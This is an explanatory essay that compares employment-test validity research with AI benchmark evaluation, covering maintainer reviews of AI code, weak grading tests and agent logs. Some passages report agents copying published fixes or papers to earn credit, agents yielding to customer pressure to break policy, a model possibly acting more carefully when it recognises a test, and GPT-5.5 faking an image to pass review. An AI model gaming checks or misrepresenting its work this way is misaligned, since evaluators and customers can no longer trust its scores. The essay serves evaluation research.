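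Suppose a test correlates .30 with performance among applicants, and 100 studies measure that correlation with no noise in the ratings. Eighty are concurrent studies with no range restriction, so their correlation is .30. In the other 20, hiring has cut the spread of scores to 67% of the spread among applicants, which lowers the correlation to about .21. The average over all 100 is .28. Correcting that average as if every study had the same restriction as the 20 gives .40, which is a third too high.

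How little range restriction concurrent studies have depends on how closely the test resembles the measure the employer used to hire. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants on a measure that correlates .50 with the test, the spread of test scores falls by only 11%. At a correlation of .70, it falls by 23%. Different types of selection method seldom correlate above .50, according to Sackett and colleagues. But a test that counts for half of a two-part hiring score will typically correlate .79 with the total, and the spread then falls by 31%.

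For cognitive ability, the argument depends on the Department of Labor data. John Hunter, who analysed the data, had no applicant scores, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores to estimate the spread among applicants. The pooled spread was about 50% larger than the spread within the average study. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, repeated the exercise on a newer set of about 38,000 workers who had taken the same tests. They reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because applicants for a single job are more alike than the whole workforce, and the result was only 6% larger than the spread within the average study. Other researchers had gone back to the technical reports behind Hunter's data, and with the same adjustment, their figure is about 16%.

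Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that the revised estimate of .31 includes no correction for range restriction. The size of that correction depends on which of the three figures is used in the standard formula. Using 6% raises the .31 to .33, 16% raises it to .35, and Hunter's 50% raises it to .44, which is still below .51. Kulikowski also notes that the .51 was for jobs of medium complexity and the .31 is for jobs of every kind, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

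Although some of the reception was hostile, one journal reviewer asked why nobody had published the argument 40 years earlier. Some practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they were relieved, because they had never been able to match the old figures in their own companies and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

### The critics' reply

Sackett and colleagues advise against correcting for range restriction without credible data on applicants. Concurrent studies have no such data, so in practice following this advice means assuming zero restriction in most of the literature. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that a lack of information about restriction is not evidence that no restriction occurred.

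The critics also say that restriction differs by test. They estimate that employees' scores are about 70% as spread out as applicants' scores on cognitive ability tests, but about 90% as spread out on personality tests. If so, leaving out the correction would understate the validity of ability tests more than that of personality tests. Correcting with a ratio of .70 raises the revised validity of ability tests from .31 to .42, the same as for structured interviews, though the interview figure might also need correction. Oh and colleagues would rather estimate the applicants' spread from national norms, with a suitable reduction, than assume that there was no restriction.

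The 70% figure is also open to the objection that started the dispute if it comes mainly from studies in which employers used the test to decide whom to hire.

Both sides cite a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh and colleagues quote its finding that concurrent and predictive studies gave roughly equal validities, which suggests similar restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that, in the same sentence, Schmitt and colleagues also reported lower validities for predictive studies in which the employer had used the test for hiring. For ability tests, the average validity was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the test played no part in hiring, and .26 in those where it did. These figures favour the revisers only modestly. Using the test to hire can explain the drop from .30 to .26, which corresponds to a reduction of about 14% in the spread of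 scores, but not the drop from .34 to .30, so the studies must also have differed in other ways.

Kulikowski argues that range restriction can be substantial even where nobody gave an ability test, because people tend to end up in jobs that suit their ability and employers select for ability indirectly when they look at degrees or hold interviews. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) also defend ability tests, but they doubt that people sort themselves into jobs this way, since most are poor judges of their own ability. They add that only 4% of the studies in the Department of Labor data concerned jobs that required a degree.

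Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's method on different grounds. Employment offices used these tests for career guidance with people who might go into almost any job, so the relevant group of applicants was the whole workforce. An employer filling one kind of job has a narrower group of applicants and should expect a lower correlation. On this view, .51 and a figure nearer .31 could both be right, for different uses of the same test.

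The choice of performance measure matters as much as the choice of correction. Cucina and Hayes averaged ability tests' correlations with two measures of performance in an older set of studies, correcting for unreliability but not for range restriction. The average was .27 with supervisors' ratings and .49 with hands-on tests of the work. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance, and that ability may better predict technical skill or success in training.

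They call their policy of not correcting when in doubt conservative, since it is more likely to understate validity than to overstate it. The policy is cautious if the main danger is trusting a test too much, but less so if an employer drops a useful test because the published figure is too low.

### Data from this century

The data behind the .51 are more than 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled only 21st-century studies, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The observed correlation between ability and overall performance averaged .16. It rose to .22 after correction for unreliable ratings and, in the predictive studies, for range restriction.

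This doesn't settle the argument about corrections, because the concurrent studies were again not corrected for range restriction, and Sackett is a co-author. But the observed correlation, before any correction, is also low. Schmitt and colleagues' averages for ability tests ranged from .26 to .34, and an earlier meta-analysis of clerical jobs, cited by Cucina and Hayes, found .21 and .23.

An early version of the work suggested that the economy had changed. Manufacturing jobs, which dominated the old data, are now a smaller share of employment, and supervisors may give more weight to teamwork, which ability tests predict less well. Cucina and Hayes find this paradoxical because, they argue, work has become more complex, and ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Both changes could be happening, in which case the criterion has grown to include things the tests never predicted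 well.

Another worry was that recent studies might be a biased sample. Researchers often include an ability test to show that their new test improves on it, and they would have reason to publish when the ability test did badly. Sackett and colleagues compared studies that reported such an improvement, studies that didn't, and studies that never looked for one, and found no difference in the validity of the ability tests.

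Schmidt and Hunter's formula estimates how much an employer gains by using a test. It multiplies the test's validity by the standard deviation of workers' output and by the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the applicants' mean. For skilled work, they put the standard deviation of output at 32% of the average. An employer who hires the top half of applicants, whose average score is .80, would then get about 13% more output than by hiring at random if validity is .51, 8% more if it is .31, and just under 6% more if it is .22. Any of these gains could justify a cheap test, but might not justify an expensive one.

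### Combining tests

Most employers use more than one test, and a combination can predict better than any of its parts. The gain from adding a test depends on its validity and on how little it overlaps with the others. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, ability tests have a validity of .51. Integrity tests, which employers use to screen out people likely to steal or fight at work, have a validity of .41. Scores on the two tests are uncorrelated, so the best weighted combination has a validity of √(.51² + .41²), or .65. A structured interview predicts better than an integrity test, but it correlates .30 with ability, so combining it with an ability test gives a validity of only .63.

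Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of up to five methods. The average was .51 with older estimates and .47 with the revised ones, and they take this as reassurance that selection still works. But the older estimates came from a table published in 2011, and the drop is much larger for Schmidt and Hunter's own best pair. The combined validity of ability and integrity tests falls from .65 to .44 if each test has the revised validity of .31 and the two are still assumed to be uncorrelated.

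The revision lowers the contribution of ability tests more than it lowers the combined validity of the methods. With the older estimates, a combination of six methods had a validity of .66, and .46 without the ability test. With the revised estimates, it falls only from .61 to .56 when the ability test is removed. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) also found that leaving out ability tests generally had little or no effect on validity. This matters to employers in the United States because Black and White applicants' average scores differ more on ability tests than on the other common methods. Many employers had accepted the resulting gap in hiring rates as necessary for accurate selection.

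AI developers also combine tests, usually by averaging benchmarks, but the gain will be small if the benchmarks overlap as much as they did across the wide range of models in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*. Two benchmarks that each correlate .40 with performance have a combined correlation of .57 with it if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only .41 if they correlate .90.

### What AI evaluators can expect from outcome data

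The researchers in this dispute have far more outcome data than anyone has for an AI benchmark, and they agree on most of the formulas. Yet their estimates of the correlation between the best-known test and job performance range from .22 to .51. For two candidates picked at random, the higher scorer would be the better performer 57% of the time under the lowest estimate and 67% under the highest. Much of the disagreement is about applicants who are missing from the data because nobody hired or tested them. AI evaluators similarly lack data on models that developers never released, so a corrected correlation for a benchmark is hard to judge unless the uncorrected correlation and the assumed range restriction are reported with it.

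Small samples will also make AI benchmarks seem to work in some companies and not in others. Suppose a benchmark correlates .50 with performance everywhere, and many companies each check it on 12 models. Most of the correlations they find will fall between about −.10 and .83.

Psychologists got around this problem by pooling studies, which worked because each study tested different people and the errors tended to cancel out. Companies that test AI, however, would often be studying the same dozen leading models. If one of those models does better on the benchmark than in real work, it will distort every company's result in the same direction, so pooling a hundred studies may provide little more information than pooling a few.

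## Work samples and everyday performance in people

An employer who doubts general ability tests can instead give applicants a work sample, a test in which they do part of the actual job. A mechanic might align a motor, for example, or a police recruit might fire at targets. Work samples predict supervisors' ratings only slightly better than ability tests do, even though the tasks come from the job itself. People who do well on a work sample also don't always do well in their daily work.

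### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished between using a test as a sign of some trait the employer believes the job requires, such as mechanical aptitude, and using it as a sample of the job behaviour itself. According to Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, they took past performance to be the best predictor of future performance, so they advised employers to search an applicant's work history for examples of what the job demands, and to use a work sample if they found none.

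An employer who uses a sign has to infer the trait from the score and then infer job performance from the trait. With a sample, the employer doesn't need to infer a trait, but still has to assume that the tasks on the test represent the rest of the job. Smith gives further reasons to expect samples to do better, mostly from a 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino. Abilities may interact, so that skilled hands are of little use to a mechanic who can't find the fault, and adding separate scores for dexterity and reasoning would miss this. People also have working habits that show only when they work. Another reason is that a work sample may simply pick out applicants who have done the job before. An employer who trains new staff would then turn away people who could soon have caught up.

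One study that Smith describes went much as Wernimont and Campbell would have hoped. Campion (1972) had maintenance mechanics at a food company install pulleys and belts, repair a gearbox, align a motor, and fit a sprocket to a shaft. Their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of their use of tools, their accuracy, and their general mechanical ability. None of the written tests the mechanics took had a statistically significant correlation with any of these ratings.

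Inskeep (1971) found almost no correlation between sewing-machine operators' piece-rate earnings and their scores on three tests that imitated operations in shirt-making. In one test, the operator sewed along a pattern on a production machine geared to run more slowly. The correlations were −.02, −.06 and −.08. Inskeep offered no explanation, but Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of job performance.

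### Why the estimate for work samples fell

Asher and Sciarrino's review made work samples look like excellent predictors of job performance. It found that 43% of the correlations between tests of physical work and job performance were above .50, compared with 21% for tests that involved language or dealing with people. Ten years later, a meta-analysis by Hunter and Hunter put the corrected validity of work samples at .54, the figure that topped the 1998 ranking of selection methods.

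Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, went back to the studies behind the major reviews. Asher and Sciarrino's review included some tests that were not work samples: written tests of job knowledge, and situational judgement tests, in which candidates say how best to handle a problem at work.

Some of the older studies also left out the middle third of the workers and compared only the best with the worst. This is the reverse of range restriction. It makes the spread of scores about 21% wider than among all the workers, so a test that really correlates .40 with performance appears to correlate .47.

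In other studies, the people who judged job performance had run the work sample test themselves or knew the scores. Roth and colleagues found six correlations from such studies, and they averaged .69. Six correlations are few, and these studies may have differed from the rest in other ways, but .69 is far above any average from the uncontaminated studies. This suggests that criterion contamination can do much more harm than the research on assessment centres implied.

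After excluding these studies, Roth and colleagues found an average observed correlation of .26, or .33 after correction for unreliable performance measures. It isn't clear how much of the drop from .54 comes from the faults, because Hunter and Hunter kept no list of the studies they had pooled. Newer data account for some of it, since the remaining studies published up to 1982 had a corrected average of .40 and the later ones .31.

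The .33 estimate may be too low. Only one of the correlations came from job applicants, so Roth and colleagues could not correct for range restriction. Anyone who sided with the critics in the dispute over ability tests would want to raise this estimate too.

Sackett and colleagues adopted the .33 estimate, which puts work samples barely ahead of ability tests, at .31. Work samples are more consistent between settings, however, with a standard deviation of .09 and a lower 80% bound of .21, compared with .13 for ability tests.

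Sackett and colleagues interpret the high ranking of job-specific methods as support for samples over signs. The support is loose because one of these methods, the written knowledge test, is hardly a sample of the job. How closely a test fits the job may matter more than how realistic it looks.

Work sample scores also correlate with general ability. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of .32 between the two kinds of test, and perhaps nearer .48 without range restriction. Adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by .06. Work samples are no use for choosing among applicants who will learn the job only after they are hired.

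### Hands-on tests in the US military

A work sample can also serve as the standard for judging other measures. In the 1980s the US armed services ran the Job Performance Measurement project to link enlistment standards to job performance. Until then they had mostly checked their entrance tests against training grades, which came largely from written exams. Gottfredson counts at least 16 types of performance measure in the project. The services used hands-on tests as the benchmark for the others because hands-on tests came closest to the work.

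The test for Marine riflemen is an example of how the military services built work-sample tests. Its core covered 12 basic duties, including land navigation, first aid, communications and handling mines. Each duty had a weight between 1 and 3, and land navigation counted three times as much as hand grenades.

Some tasks were too dangerous, slow or expensive to test hands-on. The Air Force assessed these through interviews in which airmen explained how they would do the task, often with the equipment in front of them. Interview scores correlated .81 with hands-on scores among air traffic controllers, but only .54 among jet engine mechanics. The interviews covered tasks that the hands-on tests left out, so the correlation would have fallen short of 1 even if the interviews had measured skill perfectly. Still, a mechanic who can describe a repair well may not carry it out well.

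The National Research Council reports how well recruits' general entrance score predicted hands-on performance in 23 jobs. All the correlations were positive, ranging from .10 for air traffic controllers and jet engine mechanics to .49 for Marine machine gunners. Sampling error explains part of this spread. The median was .26, or .38 after correction for range restriction. The correction was large for some jobs, raising the figure for specialists in precision measuring equipment from .28 to .66.

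These correlations were modest, but the differences between groups were sizeable. Among 7,093 service members, those with the highest entrance scores did slightly better on the hands-on tests in their first year than those with the lowest scores did after more than three years in the job.

Supervisors' ratings agreed only weakly with the hands-on tests. In nine Army jobs, ratings of how well soldiers did their specific job correlated between .18 and .28 with hands-on scores. Written tests of job knowledge correlated more strongly with those scores in every job, between .35 and .57. Noise explains part of the weak agreement. Earlier research found a reliability of .52 for ratings in general and .72 for hands-on tests in one Navy job. If the same figures applied here, correcting for both would raise a correlation of .25 to .41, still far below the 1.0 expected if ratings and hands-on tests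 measured the same thing.

The Council suggests that the ratings may reflect effort, leadership, personal discipline and military bearing, which the services care about but a hands-on test doesn't assess. The Army found that measures of personality and interests improved predictions of these qualities but added little to predictions of technical skill. So even a test made of real job tasks, with weights set by experts, suffers from criterion deficiency, because it leaves out qualities that matter on the job, such as whether others can rely on the soldier.

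When the test and the criterion are both work samples, they may correlate highly just because they are alike. Smith cites a 1982 review by Robertson and Kandola, which found a median correlation of .75 between tests of decision-making and performance in an assessment centre. Robertson and Kandola warned that such figures are closer to reliability than to validity, because someone still has to show that either test is related to the job. An AI developer who validates one realistic benchmark against another has the same problem.

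### Maximum and typical performance

Hands-on tests also differ from daily work in the conditions under which people do them. The psychologist Lee Cronbach had separated ability tests, which ask for people's best, from tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, explain how Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) extended the idea from tests to the job itself. Performance is at its maximum when three conditions hold:

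- workers know that someone is evaluating them;
- they have accepted an instruction to do their best;
- the period is short enough for them to keep up full effort.

Typical performance is what people achieve over a long period, without special instructions and without thinking about being evaluated. A work sample test in hiring measures maximum performance, because it is short and candidates know they are being evaluated and are told to do their best. Most real situations fall between the two.

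Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' performance on a job sample test with four weeks of their daily work at the till. They studied 635 new hires and 735 existing staff from 12 supermarket chains. *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010) gives the correlations between the test and daily work. For speed, they were .14 in one sample and .32 in the other, and for accuracy, .11 and .17. Unreliable measurement can't explain these low correlations, because the measures were highly reliable. Even at .32, the faster of two cashiers on the test would also be faster in daily work only 60% of the time. At .11, the more accurate cashier on the test would be more accurate in daily work 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

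The cashiers may be an extreme case. Beus and Whitman (2012) pooled the research on maximum and typical performance and estimated the correlation at .42, which raises the odds to about 64%. The correlation varied with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting.

It is also hard to compare maximum and everyday performance fairly. In a 2007 article that Klehe and Latham quote, Sackett said that a fair comparison requires reliable measures of both, taken in the same way and at the same time. Field studies generally don't meet these conditions. Some measured maximum performance in an assessment centre, and others took the best result from a worker's normal output. Laboratory studies can hold everything else equal, but they are too short to show what people do over months. An average of such studies is a rough guide at best.

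The usual explanation for the gap is motivation, which psychologists break down into three choices: whether to work on the task, how hard to work, and how long to keep going. Under maximum conditions nearly everyone makes the same choices, so the remaining differences in performance mostly reflect ability. In daily work these choices vary from person to person, so ability explains less of the difference in performance.

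In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson (2007) had students spend 90 minutes looking up the prices of computer hardware on two retailers' websites. The task was deliberately tedious, with the quick-search function blocked, and eight people walked out and gave up their reward. Among the 138 who provided usable data, effort rose when the researchers introduced conditions meant to elicit maximum performance. Under those conditions, differences in effort predicted performance less well, and knowledge and skill predicted it better.

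Studies outside the laboratory have mostly found the same pattern. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) covered 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, and found that general mental ability was related to their maximum but not their typical performance. Klehe and Latham had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted teamwork over the term, but only ability predicted it during a five-day period of maximum performance.

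This might be what happened to the sewing-machine operators. Inskeep timed them in seconds, but their earnings depended on the pace they kept up through whole shifts. A maximum measure is sometimes the right one, though. In Xu's example, an accountancy firm in the Canadian tax season may care more about what its staff can do under pressure in those months than about their average performance over the year.

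### Which causes of the gap apply to AI

Motivation has no clear counterpart in an AI model. A model does not get bored, and given the same settings and input, it does the same computation for the thousandth invoice of the day as for the first. If psychologists are right that motivation causes most of the gap between people's test performance and their everyday performance, a realistic test could predict everyday performance better for AI than it does for cashiers.

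Two of the conditions for maximum performance have partial counterparts in AI models. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might be more careful on the test, as a person under observation would be. Effort resembles computing time, which evaluators often increase as part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Customers may not want to pay for as much computing time, and the evaluator can measure the resulting gap between test and use by rerunning the test at the setting customers use.

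The short duration of tests matters for AI too, but for a different reason. People tire or lose interest during a long task, while a model's errors can accumulate. For example, model A might get 99% of single steps right but never notice a mistake, while model B gets 97% right but later catches and repairs three-quarters of its mistakes. A test made of single steps would measure both rates accurately and rank A higher. But on a 100-step job where one unrepaired mistake ruins the result, B would be the better choice, succeeding 47% of the time compared with 37% for A.

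Work samples also come with clearer instructions and better-prepared materials than everyday work, because their designers need to score everyone in the same way. Campion's mechanics received a gearbox to repair, whereas a mechanic in a factory may hear only that a line has stopped and have to work out that the gearbox is to blame. AI benchmarks, even those built from real work, also usually come with a complete task description and the right files. A customer may write one vague sentence and attach last year's spreadsheet. The job then includes working out what the customer wants and noticing that the file is out of date, which the benchmark does not test.

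The figure of .42 therefore doesn't apply to AI. It includes the effect of motivation, which models lack, and it comes largely from studies that tried to keep the task the same, so it is little evidence of how missing files and vague requests affect performance. But evaluators can study these causes more easily in AI than psychologists could in people. They can give a model the same task with a full briefing and then with the customer's original message and untidy folder, in a fresh session each time, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

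## Expert reviews of AI work on realistic tasks

Automated tests can show that a program runs, but not whether the people who asked for it would keep it. Researchers have therefore had experts judge what AI systems produce on benchmarks built from real jobs. Like the military's hands-on tests, these benchmarks are work samples. The reviews provide content evidence by showing how much of the work a score covers. They can't provide criterion-related evidence, because the reviewers don't observe how a model performs once it is in use.

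### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that people reported in real open-source software projects. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code as it stood at the time, and has to change the code so that a set of automated tests passes. In a real project, a change must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, who reads it and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

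In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would have merged AI-written changes. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models (four versions of Claude, and GPT-5). They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

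The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had already satisfied a maintainer, so the criterion was clearly noisy. Such noise weakens correlations and also lowers pass rates, because maintainers this inconsistent would reject even good work about a third of the time.

METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below the automated scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

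METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection. That looks reasonable, because in a side check of 27 problems, the maintainers found only one where a valid fix had failed the tests.

The adjustment is less certain because it depends on 47 decisions, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. Given sampling error, the true acceptance rate for human changes could be between about 54% and 80%, which would make the gap 15 to 29 points. Dividing by .68 also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good work. If they sometimes accept bad work too, the adjusted merge rates are too high and the real gap is wider.

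Maintainers also rated how close each change was to something they would merge. The human changes averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones probably fell short only on details. But even when METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the models' results were only about half their automated scores.

Some of the rejected AI changes had passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems in the study, compared with 51 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was barely higher. Most of the progress was a shift from code that failed the tests to code that worked but was badly written.

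The gap was 18 points for the project scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was strict. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. This difference mostly disappeared when METR included only the models that had led the field at their release.

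METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. The agents had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

The reviews also differed somewhat from ordinary ones. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this favoured the AI. They may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have favoured the humans. The 24 points describe single attempts by models that are now old, so simply subtracting them from a current model's score would be unreliable.

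### Comparing the task with its tests

Having maintainers review hundreds of changes is slow and expensive. Comparing a benchmark's grading code with what the task asks for is cheaper. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) does this by distinguishing the required work product, which is whatever the task has to leave behind for the next person or system, from the evaluated result, which is the part of that product the score covers. Benchmark makers usually conflate the two.

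One task in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of commercially valuable software engineering, asks for a script that uploads a file of user records to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file in the right format arrives in the right place. None compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts that spoiled the data: one uploaded five dummy users, one only the first row, and one scrambled all the email addresses. All three passed all six tests. One additional test caught all three and still passed the correct solution.

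Hua and colleagues then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of the same type, in which the agent has to connect several software services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything that should match the source data. In 10 they checked some of it, and in three they checked none. An agent could therefore deliver altered data and still pass 13 of the 25 tasks. One of the three tasks without these checks requires a script that archives support tickets. A script that uploaded a table with headings but no rows, without reading the tickets, passed all 14 of that task's tests.

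Hua and colleagues got these counts mostly by reading code, and ran spoiled scripts on only two of the tasks. Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25. The weak tests were concentrated in tasks that produce many records, perhaps because one value is easier to check than a whole table. The audit doesn't show that any agent took advantage of the weak tests. Most agents may have uploaded the right data, but a customer who needs accurate records can't tell from the score whether they did.

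A test can leave out part of a job and still be sound. Hua and colleagues call an omission an evaluation gap if the instructions or the benchmark makers' own claims require something that isn't scored. If only the wider job requires it, they call it a scope boundary, and the score is still valid for the narrower claim. For example, in one task, an AI has to design a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. A real grants office would also need someone to sign off the tool and file it, but these steps are a scope boundary because they aren't part of the task's instructions.

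OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, is presented as a test of reasoning from documents. But the score depends only on the final number, so a model that remembered the number would get full marks. This is an evaluation gap. Benchmark makers can easily turn such a gap into a boundary by claiming less, which would at least tell buyers what the score means.

### Reading the agents' logs

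Agents usually leave a log of the files they opened, the commands they ran and the web pages they visited. Researchers can use these logs to find out how an agent got its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes cases in which the score was too high. Some agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts. Others found the fix they were supposed to write in later code in the project's version history.

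Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do in practice, so what matters is whether the agent would still succeed in different circumstances. An agent that succeeds by finding a published fix can't do the same with a customer's new bug, because no fix has been published. Their argument is a reply to the objection that an employer might be delighted with a worker who finds an existing answer instead of inventing a new one.

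How often agents earn credit through shortcuts depends heavily on the benchmark. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, used an AI judge to search 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks for such shortcuts. On one set of research-level science questions, about two-thirds of the successful runs had benefited from a shortcut, mostly by finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. On several other benchmarks, the judge found no shortcuts. Most of those were in-house benchmarks at Tencent, where some of the researchers work, and agents may have had nothing online to copy. The judge also missed some shortcuts. People checked 53 of the science logs by hand and found copying in 38, of which the judge had caught 29.

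Reading logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent must serve a simulated customer and follow the airline's written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a model answer that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The score was the share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts. Across 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults.

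The models therefore averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. That may partly reflect which tasks the researchers examined, because they developed their method on tasks that nearly every agent had failed. Searching among failures mostly turns up faults that lower the score. When a faulty task accepts bad work, the result looks like a success, so nobody has an obvious reason to read the log.

Even without the faulty tasks, the score was not a good guide to customer service. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to this pressure. An airline whose customers often argue would learn more from that difference than from the overall score.

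OpenAI had recommended the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after reviewing its tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed, and others barely checked the requested feature, so incomplete solutions passed.

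The best model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have correctly guessed an unstated requirement, which is much easier if it saw the original fix in training. Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them may partly cancel out in an average, but not equally for every model.

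### What counts as acceptable work

Several newer benchmarks, including GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and FrontierCode, score AI work against an expert's standard of what is acceptable. Each of these three uses a different standard.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Most tasks call for something like a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert ranks the model's work and a human professional's side by side, without knowing which is which.

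The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. The projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that sells an AI programmer called Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a change. Automated tests and an AI reviewer then apply these criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a score that also depends on less important qualities such as readability.

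| Benchmark | Tasks | Who judges | What counts as acceptable | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | An expert who doesn't know which work is the AI's | The AI's work wins or ties | About 74% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects in 23 freelance fields | Human evaluators | A client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
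| FrontierCode | 150 code changes | Tests and an AI reviewer, using maintainers' criteria | It meets every essential criterion | Average score of 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks (June 2026) |

The results in the table are not on a common scale. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both ask whether the AI did at least as well as a professional. But in the first half of 2026, the best published result on the Remote Labor Index was still 4.17%, while GDPval's makers reported about 74%. Differences between the tasks must explain much of this gap, since a video or a 3D model is harder for an AI to produce and inspect than a memo.

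Random errors by judges also affect benchmarks differently. Suppose a model's work is better than the professional's on 10% of tasks, and the expert picks the worse one 20% of the time. The model will then win 26% of comparisons, because errors in a two-way choice pull the result towards 50%. When a maintainer accepts or rejects single changes, errors can push the acceptance rate for good work well below 100%, as they did in METR's study, where it was 68%.

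FrontierCode scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150, which implies roughly 87% on the 50 easiest under the same rules. These figures are from the benchmark's launch in June 2026. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, which Epoch AI treats as a separate benchmark on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

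Maintainers' criteria can be exacting. On one FrontierCode task, Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the first line of a long warning message with the required new function and the remaining lines with an older command. The solution failed because the message would split up if someone later changed where warnings go. A test of the program's behaviour could not have caught this, because the output was the same either way. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misjudges far fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro does, though they made that comparison themselves.

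Results on the Remote Labor Index have risen fastest. When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) says that in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

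The rise is due only partly to better models; the way the agents were run also contributed. For the July results, the evaluators gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. METR's agents had no such help, and it might have improved some of the code that the maintainers rejected.

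The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators', then applied it to two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. To notice the mismatch, a judge had to open the 3D file and look around, which AI agents still did badly.

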